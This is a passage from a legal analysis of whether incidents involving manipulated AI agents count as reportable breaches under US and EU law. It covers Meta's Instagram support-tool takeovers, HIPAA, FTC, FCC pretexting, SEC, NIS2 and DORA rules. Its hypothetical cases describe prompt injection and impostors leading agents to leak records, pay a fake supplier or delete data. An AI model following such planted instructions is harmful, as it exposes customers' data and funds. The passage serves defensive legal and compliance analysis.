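The count could be too low if the attackers also got past two-factor authentication, as Tangermann reported. That seems less likely, because Meta says the attackers could not log in to accounts that had it, and Krebs on Security reports that the people who released the video said the same.

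It is also unclear where all these people live. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026), from a website about class actions, assumes they are all in the United States, but the Maine form gives only a total. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million residents and 67 affected users. At the same rate, the whole country would have fewer than 7,000 affected users. This estimate is crude because the attackers wanted valuable accounts, which may be concentrated in other states. Still, the total probably includes users abroad, and Meta would also have had to consider the rules on personal data breaches for any users in the EU or the UK.

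### What Meta's account concedes

In its letter, Meta wrote that "unauthorized third parties" had "exploited" a vulnerability. That wording would make it difficult for Meta to argue later that its own tool authorised the access by sending the link. Meta also admitted that a check which should have rejected these requests did not work.

Meta firmly denies only that the AI tool was at fault. This denial hardly matters for breach notification, because none of the three state definitions depends on whether a model made a poor judgement or ordinary code lacked a check. It could matter in a negligence lawsuit or under California's separate requirement that businesses maintain reasonable security. But Meta is still responsible for a missing check in its own code, so the distinction protects the AI's reputation more than it protects the company.

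If Meta's account is right, the takeovers are also weaker evidence that language models are easy to trick than the headlines suggested. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots, like human support staff, are vulnerable to persuasion and trickery. In this case little persuasion was needed, and an ordinary web form with the same bug would have sent out the same links. Meta doesn't say whether it ever expected the assistant to spot suspicious requests.

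Meta also told Nebraska it was "unaware of what, if any, personal information was accessed", and listed what the attackers could have reached, including contact details, dates of birth, direct messages and linked accounts. Meta did not explain in the letter why 44 days passed before it noticed. It described only the reset links, so it is unclear whether the tool also attached the attacker's address to the account, as the video appeared to show.

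### Whether Meta had to notify anyone

Filing a breach notice does not prove that the law required one. Meta headed its letter "Incident Notification", did not use the word "breach" and cited no statute. Most of the information it listed is not of a type that these laws protect. The breach laws in California, New York and Maine do not list dates of birth, phone numbers or private messages as protected information, though a message would be covered if it contained something like a Social Security number.

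The best argument for a duty relies on login details. In Maine, a person's name together with "account passwords or personal identification numbers or other access codes" is personal information. A reset link or one-time code lets whoever holds it into the account, so it is reasonable to call it an access code. It can qualify even without the name if it would let someone fraudulently assume the person's identity, and a hijacker can post and send messages as the account's owner. If a court accepted this argument, Maine's harm test would be easy to meet, because the attackers had already misused some of the accounts.

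Meta could answer that its system created each code at the attacker's request, so he acquired nothing that belonged to the user. Few judges are likely to accept this, since the code was valuable only because it opened the user's account.

The case is weaker in California and New York, which protect a username or email address only when the outsider also gets the account's password or the answer to its security question. Neither state adds Maine's "other access codes". The attackers replaced each password with one of their own and never learned the original, so on a strict reading they acquired no listed data. On a looser reading, they ended up with a username and a working password, which is the situation these provisions are meant to deal with. California lets a company respond to the loss of such login details with an electronic notice telling people to change their passwords.

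Meta therefore plausibly had a duty to notify in Maine, but its duty elsewhere is more doubtful, and its filings look more like caution than an admission. ClaimDepot reports that it also filed in California and Vermont. A company with users in every state has good reason to send everyone much the same letter, because an unnecessary notice costs little and missing a required one can lead to penalties. Meta also knew that attorneys general cared about hijacked accounts. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, 41 of them wrote to the company about the problem in March 2024, warning that scammers could read private messages and pose as the user.

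### What regulators and courts have done since

No regulator or court appears to have decided whether the Instagram takeovers met a state's definition of a breach. In Sara Isgur's *Class Action Complaint* (2024), a similar case that predates the AI tool, a Facebook user accuses Meta of letting hackers take hundreds of thousands of accounts and the personal information in them. Her claim relies on Meta's terms of service and privacy policy, so a ruling on it could establish what Meta promised its users without deciding what a breach statute requires.

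State attorneys general are taking more interest in AI, but mostly for reasons other than security breaches. Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expect them to press chatbot developers harder after 52 attorneys general settled claims that Meta's platforms are addictive and harmful to children. Those concerns are about what a chatbot does to the person using it, so they offer little guidance to a company whose AI support agent has let an impostor into someone else's account.

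### Incident A under the three statutes

The result in Incident A depends on how far the impostors get. If the company restores the 1,000 email addresses before anyone resets a password, it probably has nothing to report in any of the three states, because an email address alone is not on any of their lists. In the EU, changing the addresses is an integrity breach that the company must at least record.

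Once an impostor resets a password and logs in, the company faces the same argument about login details as Meta, and Maine is again the state most likely to require notice. The company may have to give notice anyway because of what the account contains. An online pharmacy that shows a customer's name and prescriptions would have to notify people in California and New York, because both states' laws cover medical information. If a clothes shop shows past orders and the last four digits of a bank card, any duty to notify would depend on the login details alone.

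The company should decide whether these laws apply without waiting for proof that an impostor copied anything. California's duty to notify covers data that the company reasonably believes an unauthorised person has acquired, and New York's also covers data that such a person has only accessed. If an impostor logs in to a pharmacy account and opens the prescriptions page, that access meets New York's test even if he saves nothing.

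### Incident B under the three statutes

In Incident B the stranger has a copy of the records, so they were clearly acquired. All three states would very likely treat the acquisition as unauthorised, and no exception fits. The duty then depends almost entirely on what the 600 records contain.

| Contents of the records | California | New York | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, email addresses and order histories | No notice | No notice | No notice |
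| Names and Social Security numbers | Notice | Notice | Notice |
| Names and medical details | Notice | Notice | No notice |
| Names and passport numbers | Notice | No notice | No notice |
| Names and card numbers, without security codes | Doubtful | Notice if the number works alone | Notice if the number works alone |
| Email addresses and working passwords | Notice | Notice | Notice |

The entries for Maine assume that misuse is reasonably possible, which is hard to deny when the recipient obtained the records by trickery. These laws generally exempt encrypted data, but the exemption is unlikely to help the company, because an assistant has to read records unencrypted to work with them and would normally send them on unencrypted.

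The lists can omit information even when people would badly want to know that a stranger had it. A debt adviser's notes on 600 clients, with names and the reasons they fell behind on their bills, might contain no listed data. The same is true of the private messages in Incident D, unless one of the friends had written down a password or an account number.

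## US federal rules for health, financial and telephone records

Federal rules for health, financial and telephone records protect some information that state lists omit, because they generally cover most of what a business holds about a patient or customer. Most of them define a breach by whether a rule permitted the disclosure or whether the person concerned authorised it, so a disclosure can be a breach even if the AI agent that made it had a valid login. These rules usually apply in addition to state laws, so a company may have to send notices under both.

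### The HIPAA breach rule

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most clinics and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its breach rule, *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (eCFR), covers the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of patient information "in a manner not permitted" by HIPAA's Privacy Rule, if this compromises the information's security or privacy. The Privacy Rule specifies who may receive patient information and for what purpose, so a clinic may send a test result to the patient's specialist but not to a stranger.

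Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* explains that the health department (HHS) defined "unauthorized", the word used in the underlying statute, as not permitted by the Privacy Rule. This definition stops a clinic from arguing that its assistant had permission to open the file, which the statute's wording alone might have allowed.

Once a disclosure breaks the Privacy Rule, HIPAA presumes a breach. The clinic can rebut the presumption only by demonstrating a low probability that someone compromised the information. Its risk assessment must consider at least four factors:

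- the kind and amount of information, and how easily someone could identify the patients
- who used or received it
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the clinic has reduced the risk.

An earlier version of the rule covered only incidents that posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm. HHS replaced that test with the presumption in 2013. The change matters for AI agents because the clinic bears the burden of proof, and a clinic that can't reconstruct its assistant's tool calls will struggle to demonstrate anything about them.

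The rule has three exceptions. The first covers a staff member, or another person acting under the clinic's authority, who unintentionally opens or uses a record in good faith and within the scope of that authority. The second covers an accidental disclosure between two people at the same organisation who are both authorised to see patient information. These two exceptions apply only if the information is not further used or disclosed in a way the Privacy Rule forbids. The third covers a disclosure where the clinic believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information.

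The exception for staff could easily become relevant when a clinic uses an AI assistant. If a nurse asks for one patient's chart and the assistant opens another's, the exception covers the nurse who glances at the wrong chart and closes it. The assistant itself probably cannot be a "person acting under the authority" of the clinic, because HIPAA defines a person as a human being or an organisation.

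Suppose the 600 records in Incident B belong to a clinic's patients. No exception fits, even if software can count as a person, because the assistant sent the records to an outsider who can keep them. The risk assessment doesn't help the clinic much either. Even if the records contain only names and appointment dates, the recipient obtained them by trickery and has a copy the clinic can't get back.

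The clinic must therefore notify all 600 patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. It must notify HHS at the same time because the breach affects at least 500 people. It could report a smaller breach to HHS up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year. It would also have to tell the news media if more than 500 of the patients lived in one state, but not if 450 lived in California and 150 in New York.

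If a mail filter had blocked the assistant's email, nobody outside the clinic would have acquired or viewed the records. The clinic could then probably rebut the presumption, but it would need to keep the evidence.

### The FTC's health rule, GoodRx and Premom

Many health apps fall outside HIPAA because no clinic or insurer runs them. The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* covers many of these apps. It generally applies to an app that keeps a health record for its user and can draw information from more than one source, such as the user's own entries and a fitness tracker.

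The rule defines a breach as acquiring a person's identifiable health information without their authorisation. In 2024 the FTC added that this includes an acquisition resulting from "a data breach or an unauthorized disclosure" (quoted by the law firm Wyrick Robbins). The FTC explained that a breach is "not limited to cybersecurity intrusions or nefarious behavior" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker).

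The FTC had already applied the rule this way in two 2023 settlements, with GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, and Easy Healthcare, which makes the ovulation tracker Premom. According to the New York State Dental Association's *FTC Issues Updated Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), both companies had shared users' health data with advertising platforms, contrary to their privacy promises, and had failed to report it. Nobody had broken into their systems or tricked them into sharing the data. GoodRx agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million and Easy Healthcare $100,000.

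A US health app that sells its users' records without their authorisation must report the sale as a breach. This goes further than the GDPR, under which a company that deliberately sells its customer list can argue that its security has not failed.

Both cases settled, so no court tested the FTC's interpretation, though the 2024 amendment has since made it part of the rule. The interpretation seems much less controversial when the recipient is a thief. GoodRx could say that it had chosen to deal with the advertising platforms, but when an outsider manipulates a company's agent into sending him data, the company never chose to send him anything.

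The rule excludes properly encrypted data. It also presumes that anyone who had access to data also acquired it, unless the company has reliable evidence otherwise. The FTC's example of such evidence is an employee who opens a record by accident and logs off without reading it. Unlike HIPAA, the rule has no harm test, so a company can't avoid notifying by showing that misuse of the acquired data is unlikely.

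If the 600 records in Incident B come from a health app, the case is simpler than the clinic's, because the users did not authorise a stranger to have their records, even though they may have agreed to let an AI assistant read them. The app's maker has to notify all 600 users within 60 days and the FTC at the same time. As with HIPAA, a breach affecting fewer than 500 people goes into an annual report to the regulator instead. The app's maker must also tell the media if at least 500 of the users live in one state.

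### The FTC's Safeguards Rule

The Safeguards Rule applies to many financial businesses other than banks, including mortgage lenders, tax preparers and credit counsellors. Since May 2024 they have had to report what the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023) calls a "notification event". Such an event happens when someone obtains a customer's unencrypted information "without the authorization of the individual" it concerns.

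In *Safeguards Snafu*, the law firm Kelley Drye calls this definition surprising. The FTC had proposed using the rule's existing term "security event", which mostly concerns unauthorised access to an information system, or its disruption or misuse. The final wording instead depends on whether the customer gave permission, so a lender can't rely on having authorised its own agent. Read literally, it could also cover data that a lender deliberately shares without asking the customer.

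The FTC also dropped a test based on misuse. Under its proposal, a lender would have reported an event only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers and someone had misused the data or was reasonably likely to. The FTC decided that the misuse test would let companies avoid reporting by underestimating the likelihood of misuse. The final rule lowers the threshold to 500 consumers. Like the health rule, it presumes that access led to acquisition unless the company has reliable evidence that it did not.

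Industry groups asked the FTC to limit the rule to especially sensitive data, but it refused. The rule covers customers' non-public financial information, which can include the mere fact that someone is a customer.

A lender with the 600 records in Incident B must report the incident to the FTC through an online form within 30 days of discovering it. It wouldn't have to report under this rule if the assistant had sent only 450 customers' records. The rule doesn't require the lender to tell the borrowers, because the FTC expected state laws to do that. But if the records contain only names, email addresses and loan balances, the lists in California, New York and Maine don't cover them. The borrowers might then learn of the incident only if they saw the notice on the FTC's website. The same is true for the clients of a commercial debt adviser whose agent leaks notes on why 600 of them fell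 behind on their bills.

The rule is less useful in Incident A. The FTC acknowledged that "misuse" might have included altering data, but the final definition covers only acquisition. Changing the email addresses on 1,000 loan accounts therefore doesn't trigger a report until impostors obtain, or at least gain access to, information about 500 or more customers.

A report may lead the FTC to examine the lender's security. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Elements* (2025) requires lenders to limit authorised users to the customer information they need for their duties. A lender would find it hard to justify giving access to every loan file to an assistant that reads email from strangers. The FTC accepts, though, that not every reportable event results from a violation of the rule.

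### Pretexting and the 2007 telephone rules

In the mid-2000s, many websites sold people's private telephone records. Their suppliers often obtained the records by pretexting, or posing as a customer or another authorised person. The FCC's *Implementation of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2007), an order by the federal telecoms regulator, reports that a Chicago police official obtained an undercover narcotics officer's call records within four hours, and that a blogger bought those of Wesley Clark, a former presidential candidate. It also reports that the phone company Cingular told a court that data brokers had posed as both a Cingular employee and a customer to get records from a customer service worker.

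In 2005, the privacy group EPIC petitioned the FCC for stricter rules, arguing that phone company employees were disclosing records to pretexters because of "bribery or inadequate training". Congress made pretexting for phone records a federal crime in 2006, while the Federal Trade Commission took action against data brokers (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

The FCC concentrated on the phone companies. Its 2007 rules bar them from reading out call details to a caller who hasn't given a password, and from prompting for the password with facts such as a date of birth. Without the password, a company can only send the details to an address that has been on the account for at least 30 days, or call the customer back on the account's phone number. It must also alert the customer immediately when someone changes the password or address, and it can't send the alert to the new address. If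 the company in Incident A had followed the alert rule, the real customers would have heard about the changes immediately.

The order also introduced a duty to report breaches. Under the rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information*, a breach occurs when someone "without authorization or exceeding authorization, has intentionally gained access to, used, or disclosed" a customer's records. The protected records include the numbers a customer called, when and for how long, and the services the customer bought. The company must notify the Secret Service and the FBI within seven business days of reasonably determining that there was a breach. It must then normally wait another seven business days before telling customers. The rule sets no minimum number of affected customers and does not require a showing of harm.

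### Why pretexting is the closest US precedent

A worker who answers a pretexter's call is allowed to open customer files and does so in the usual way, and the pretexter never logs in. An AI support agent that gives records to an impostor is in almost the same position.

The FCC's definition is worded similarly to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also refers to access "without authorization". Under that Act, an outsider can argue that he only sent a request and accessed nothing. That argument would make little sense under the FCC's rule, which was written in response to people who got records by tricking call-centre staff. If tricking the staff did not count as gaining access without authorisation, the rule would not cover the practice it was meant to address.

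The FCC's rule is binding, and the FCC adopted it specifically because outsiders were deceiving people who had valid access. Other precedents for manipulated agents are weaker in some respect. The EDPB treats an impostor's call as a personal data breach in Case 17 of its guidance, but the guidance is non-binding and the EDPB doesn't explain why the call counts. ChoicePoint's fraudsters had their own accounts, so they didn't need an employee to look anything up.

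The FCC has also rejected a good-faith defence for employees who are tricked into disclosing data. When it revised the rules in 2023, it proposed to exempt the good-faith acquisition of data by an "employee or agent", as most states do. EPIC objected that this could excuse workers who are deceived by a pretexter. In its *Data Breach Reporting Requirements* (2024), the FCC replied that the exception would not apply to those workers, because it covers only data that the employee does not disclose further. By that reasoning, a company could not use the exception for an AI agent that had sent records to an impostor, whether or not software counts as an "agent".

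The 2007 order is also strict about fault. The FCC said that if there was evidence of an unauthorised disclosure, it would infer that the phone company had not taken reasonable precautions. The EU's Court of Justice declined to draw that inference in the Bulgarian hacking case. WilmerHale's *FCC Releases New Rules for Safeguarding Customer Proprietary Network Information* adds that phone companies are directly responsible for how their agents protect customer records. The FCC was thinking of contractors, but a company would struggle to justify being less responsible for its own software.

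The precedent is limited because the FCC's rule binds only phone companies, including internet phone services, and was written for human staff. A court interpreting a state breach law could decide that the rule's history is irrelevant. Pretexting also resembles Incident A more than Incident B, where the emailer hides an instruction and doesn't pose as a customer. Still, if a phone company's assistant sent him call records, he would have obtained them intentionally and without authorisation, so the definition would fit.

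### The 2023 changes and the court challenge

In December 2023 the FCC voted to widen the definition to include accidental disclosures, along with several other changes.

| | 2007 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure | Not covered | Covered |
| Protected data | Call and service records | Also names with identity numbers, login details, and medical, genetic or biometric data |
| Good-faith exception | None | For employees and agents, if nobody misuses or further discloses the data |
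| Authorities to notify | Secret Service and FBI, within seven business days | Also the FCC, by the same deadline |
| Smaller breaches | Same duty | Annual summary if fewer than 500 customers are affected and harm is unlikely |
| Notice to customers | After notice to the authorities and usually a seven-business-day wait | Within 30 days, unless harm is unlikely |

The FCC's wider 2023 definition matters more when an agent makes a mistake than when someone manipulates it. An outsider who tricks an agent acts intentionally, so the 2007 wording already covers the attack. If an agent sends one customer's call records to another by mistake, nobody has intentionally obtained them, and only the 2023 wording clearly applies. The FCC chose not to cover data that are at risk without a confirmed exposure, so a phone company with a flaw like EchoLeak and no known victim would still have nothing to report.

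The new definition has not taken effect. When the FCC published the rule in February 2024, it delayed the main amendments indefinitely, and in June 2026 the federal regulations still contained the 2007 text.

Industry groups have challenged the 2023 rule in court. In 2017 Congress had used the Congressional Review Act to cancel a broader set of FCC privacy rules, which included breach notification. The Act also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form. In August 2025 a panel of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the 2023 rule by two votes to one. The majority thought a rule about breaches alone was substantially different from the whole package Congress had rejected (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The dissenting judge objected that this would let an agency reissue a rejected package one piece at a time.

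The full Sixth Circuit vacated that decision on 31 July 2026 and agreed to rehear the case (*Ohio Telecom Ass’n et al. v. FCC et al*, 2026). The judges heard arguments in October and asked both sides tough questions, according to *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act* (Neenan, 2026). The case was still undecided at the end of that month.

The FCC may also abandon the rule. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, voted against it in 2023, and Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Data Breach Rules Still Under Review, Agency Says* (2026) reported in July that the agency was still considering whether to reverse it. The FCC's lawyers still continued to defend the rule in court. The Yale Journal on Regulation commentary *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (2026) warns that the court could permanently bar every part of the rules that Congress cancelled.

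The challenge is to the 2023 changes, so the 2007 rule should stay in place if the FCC loses. A phone company whose AI agent has given call records to an impostor should follow the 2007 rule unless it has confirmed that the 2023 changes are in force.

### What the FTC can do when no breach rule applies

The FTC also has a general power to act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

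This power could apply in Incident D, where a planted instruction makes a woman's browser agent send her private messages to a stranger. If the company behind the agent had promised, with little basis, that the agent would ignore malicious instructions on web pages, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. If the company had left out ordinary safeguards, the FTC could also call that unfair, particularly to the friends whose messages leaked, since they had no say in whether she used the agent.

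Section 5 of the FTC Act is a poor substitute for a breach notification rule. It sets no deadline or reporting threshold, although FTC staff have argued since 2022 that a company may break the law by failing to disclose a breach when people need the information to protect themselves. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation. It usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, often too late for the people affected to do anything about the leak.

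The FTC has begun using its general powers to investigate AI companies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies while investigating possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). These demands are not findings that any company broke the law, and they don't require other companies to report incidents involving their agents.

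## Cybersecurity reporting when no personal data is taken

In Incident C, an outsider persuades a payments agent that a fake supplier is genuine, and the agent sends the supplier $2 million. The GDPR and the state breach laws don't apply because the outsider took no personal data. The company may still have a duty to report under rules that protect investors, banks or essential services. Most of these rules define an incident broadly but require companies to report only serious ones, so the size of the damage usually matters more than whether the outsider gained "access".

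These rules also cover damage to records. Suppose an outsider hides an instruction in a support ticket, and an operations agent that reads the ticket deletes a company's production records, such as stock levels and delivery schedules. The company needs nine hours to restore them from a backup. The deletion costs less than $2 million, but it stops the business from working, which several of the rules treat as more serious.

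### The SEC's rule for listed companies

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies listed in the United States use to announce important events, requires them to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Under eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, a cybersecurity incident is "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences" on or through the company's information systems. The occurrence must jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. The company's information systems include those it uses but doesn't own, so an agent running on a supplier's servers counts as part of them.

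A company can't avoid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rule by arguing that its agent had permission but made a mistake. In *SEC Disclosure Rule Covers Accidental Data Loss*, Casey quotes the SEC's view that "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence", even if nobody has confirmed malicious activity.

The deletion variant clearly fits the definition. Incident C is harder to classify, because the company's systems still work and its ledger accurately records the payment. If a human clerk had paid the fake supplier after a phone call, few lawyers would call it a cybersecurity incident, but an agent, unlike a clerk, is part of the company's information systems. An outsider who gets the agent to approve a fake supplier has arguably damaged the integrity of a system, and has also put a false entry in the supplier records. The company could answer that the agent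 worked as designed and only acted on false information. Courts have already heard this argument in insurance disputes over deceived employees.

In 2018 the SEC published a report on similar frauds against human employees. Nine listed companies had lost nearly $100 million in total because staff acted on emails from people posing as executives or suppliers. The SEC examined whether the companies' accounting controls were adequate and decided not to bring charges. A company that lets an agent pay new suppliers without a second check could face the same questions about its controls, even if Item 1.05 doesn't apply.

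If Incident C is a cybersecurity incident, the company still has to decide whether it is material. In the release adopting the rule, the SEC (2023) kept its general test, which is whether a reasonable shareholder would probably consider the information important, and declined to create a special one for cybersecurity. A $2 million loss is 10 percent of annual profit for a company that earns $20 million, but 0.1 percent for one that earns $2 billion. Accountants often start with a threshold of about 5 percent of profit, although SEC staff have warned against relying on a percentage alone.

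The SEC also expects companies to consider effects on their operations, brand and customer relationships. Investors might care less about the $2 million than about learning that the same agent approves every payment the company makes. Even so, most large companies could reasonably conclude that Incident C is immaterial. In the deletion variant, they would look mainly at lost sales, recovery costs and whether customers left.

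Material incidents are rare in company filings. In 2022, before the rule existed, the SEC counted 35 reports of them among 71,505 Forms 8-K. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), companies increasingly disclose non-material incidents under Item 8.01, a general heading for other events. A company unsure whether the loss in Incident C was material could use that heading without conceding that it was.

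The rule may not last. In May 2025, banking groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, arguing in part that ransomware gangs use the disclosures to pressure victims (Anagnosti and Llewellyn, 2025, *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules*). A group of financial trade associations repeated the request in April 2026 in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident was still in the federal regulations that June.

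### New York's rule on misuse of a system

Banks, insurers and other financial firms licensed in New York must follow a separate state regulation. The New York Department of Financial Services' *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) defines a cybersecurity event as any act or attempt to "gain unauthorized access to, disrupt or misuse an information system" or the information stored on it. Incident C counts as misuse, whether or not the outsider gained access, because he used the firm's payment system to pay himself.

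A firm does not have to report every event, however. As Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agencies, explains, the regulation has a second, narrower term, the "cybersecurity incident". An event becomes an incident if any of the following is true:

- the firm has to notify another government or supervisory body about it
- it is reasonably likely to cause material harm to a material part of the firm's normal operations
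- it puts ransomware into a material part of the firm's systems.

The firm then has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred to notify the department.

A large insurer that lost $2 million would operate as usual the next day, so it would probably have nothing to report. The same loss might leave a small insurance agency unable to pass on its clients' premiums, which would plainly harm its operations. Deletion of records is reportable if it stops a material part of the business, such as paying insurance claims.

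Another regulator's rule can also trigger the duty. An insurer that has to notify a federal or foreign supervisor about Incident C also has to notify New York, even if the incident did not affect its operations.

### The 36-hour rule for US banks

In 2021 the three federal banking regulators gave banks 36 hours to report a serious computer-security incident after determining that one has happened. The rule defines a computer-security incident as an occurrence that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. The definition omits the word "unauthorized", so such harm can count whether or not the agent had permission. The regulators' first draft also covered potential harm and violations of a bank's security policies, but they removed both.

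A bank must report an incident only if it has materially disrupted or degraded the bank's business, or is reasonably likely to do so. The disruption or degradation must affect the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers, operations that matter to the financial stability of the United States, or a business line whose failure would cost the bank material revenue, profit or franchise value.

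Incident C almost certainly falls below the reporting threshold. The bank has lost $2 million, but customers can still use their accounts and no business line has stopped. The bank may have to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report about a possible crime, under separate anti-money-laundering rules. The deletion variant would be reportable if many customers couldn't make payments for those nine hours, but probably not if the agent had deleted only the bank's furniture inventory.

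Companies that provide services to banks must also tell each affected bank as soon as possible about an incident that has materially disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. If a supplier's agent deleted a bank's payment records and this materially disrupted the service for nine hours, the supplier would have to tell the bank.

### The EU's NIS2 Directive

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that depend on computer networks. Authenticity means that data or a person is what it appears to be. An agent that records a fake supplier as genuine has arguably compromised the authenticity of the company's data. On that reading,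 though, any forged invoice typed into a computer could count as a cyber incident, and a national regulator might resist so broad an interpretation.

An organisation has to report an incident only if it is significant, which generally means that it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of services or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must indicate whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act.

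A 2024 implementing regulation sets a financial threshold for some digital businesses, including cloud providers, online marketplaces and social networks. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A loss of $2 million is well above that threshold, so if Incident C happens at a cloud provider and counts as an incident at all, the provider must report it.

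The implementing regulation also has separate tests for each type of business. A cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if a suspected malicious action compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data related to its service, however many customers are affected. The deletion variant meets the second test if the agent deletes customers' stored files, even if the service stays online.

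This second test also covers changes to records that don't disrupt service, which other rules miss. Suppose a planted instruction makes a cloud provider's agent alter the backup settings of 40 business customers. Nothing stops working, so nobody notices for weeks. The provider still has to report the incident, because a malicious action has compromised the integrity of data related to its service. If a US bank's agent altered the interest rates on 40 business loans in the same way, the bank would probably not have to report it under the 36-hour rule, because its business had carried on normally.

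One of the general tests in the implementing regulation refers to "unauthorised access", but it covers only suspected malicious intrusions that could cause severe disruption. The financial and data tests do not require unauthorised access, so a provider gains little by arguing that the outsider never entered its systems.

The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the NIS2 directive, unlike the GDPR, has no arrangement for dealing with a single lead regulator, so a company operating across the EU may have to notify authorities in more than one country. The European Commission plans to make common reporting templates mandatory for all member states.

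### DORA for European financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial businesses in the EU since January 2025. For these businesses, its reporting rules replace those of NIS2. DORA defines an incident related to information and communication technology (ICT) as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services.

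DORA also requires banks and payment firms to report major payment-related incidents, "whether ICT-related or not". A payment firm therefore can't avoid this requirement by arguing that its agent was deceived and its systems were secure. It only has to ask whether the event harmed its payment services or data.

To meet the severity test, the incident must affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that requires a licence. It must usually also cross at least two listed thresholds. These include costs above €100,000, downtime of more than two hours for a service that supports a critical function, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and harm to more than 10 percent of the service's clients.

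Incident C's $2 million loss is about 17 times the cost threshold, at an exchange rate of $1.20 to the euro. But if the agent made a single payment that took a few seconds and affected no clients, the incident might meet no other threshold, and the firm would not have to report it. The incident might also fail the first stage if the agent only paid the firm's own suppliers, since buying office equipment is not a licensed financial service.

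An incident doesn't need to cross a second threshold if it involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems that may lead to data losses. It is disputed whether manipulating an agent counts as unauthorised access, and DORA's rules don't make this clear. If it does, a firm whose agent could have been made to delete or leak data may have a major incident on that basis alone. A cautious firm would assume that manipulation counts, because the outsider had no permission to use the system for this purpose.

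The deletion variant is a much clearer case at a bank. If the missing records support payments, the bank exceeds the two-hour limit on downtime. It also crosses a threshold for data losses that interfere with its business objectives. The bank must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

### The US rule for critical infrastructure

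The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will eventually create a broader federal reporting duty in the United States. Organisations in 16 sectors, such as energy, health care and finance, would have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty depends on a final rule, which CISA has not yet issued. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA.

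CISA's 2024 proposal defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority". That phrase should cover the deletion variant, because the outsider who gave the instruction had no authority and the company never authorised anyone to destroy its data for him, even though it could say that its agent had authority to delete records.

The incident must also be substantial. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) lists four ways an incident can qualify: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; a significant disruption of operations; or a significant compromise through a third party.

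Only the last of these tests in the proposal mentions "unauthorized access", and a compromise of a cloud provider, another outside supplier or the supply chain must have caused that access. The other three apply whatever the cause. If an outsider manipulated a hospital's agent into deleting its operating theatre schedules, the hospital would have to report the disruption, whether or not a court would call the outsider a hacker. A hospital that lost $2 million to a fake supplier but kept treating patients probably would not have to report the loss.

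The final rule may be narrower. At CISA's town halls in June 2026, several speakers complained that the tests would flood the agency with reports of little value. Fein and colleagues note that CISA repeatedly asked for more objective criteria but did not promise any changes. White House review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until the end of December.

An organisation can already report voluntarily. The incident types on CISA's new form include malware, hacking, insider threats and social engineering, according to Mascellino. Of these, social engineering fits Incident C best. The form uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods, to describe attackers' behaviour. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, lists prompt injection in a separate catalogue for attacks on AI.

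### How many small losses can escape every threshold

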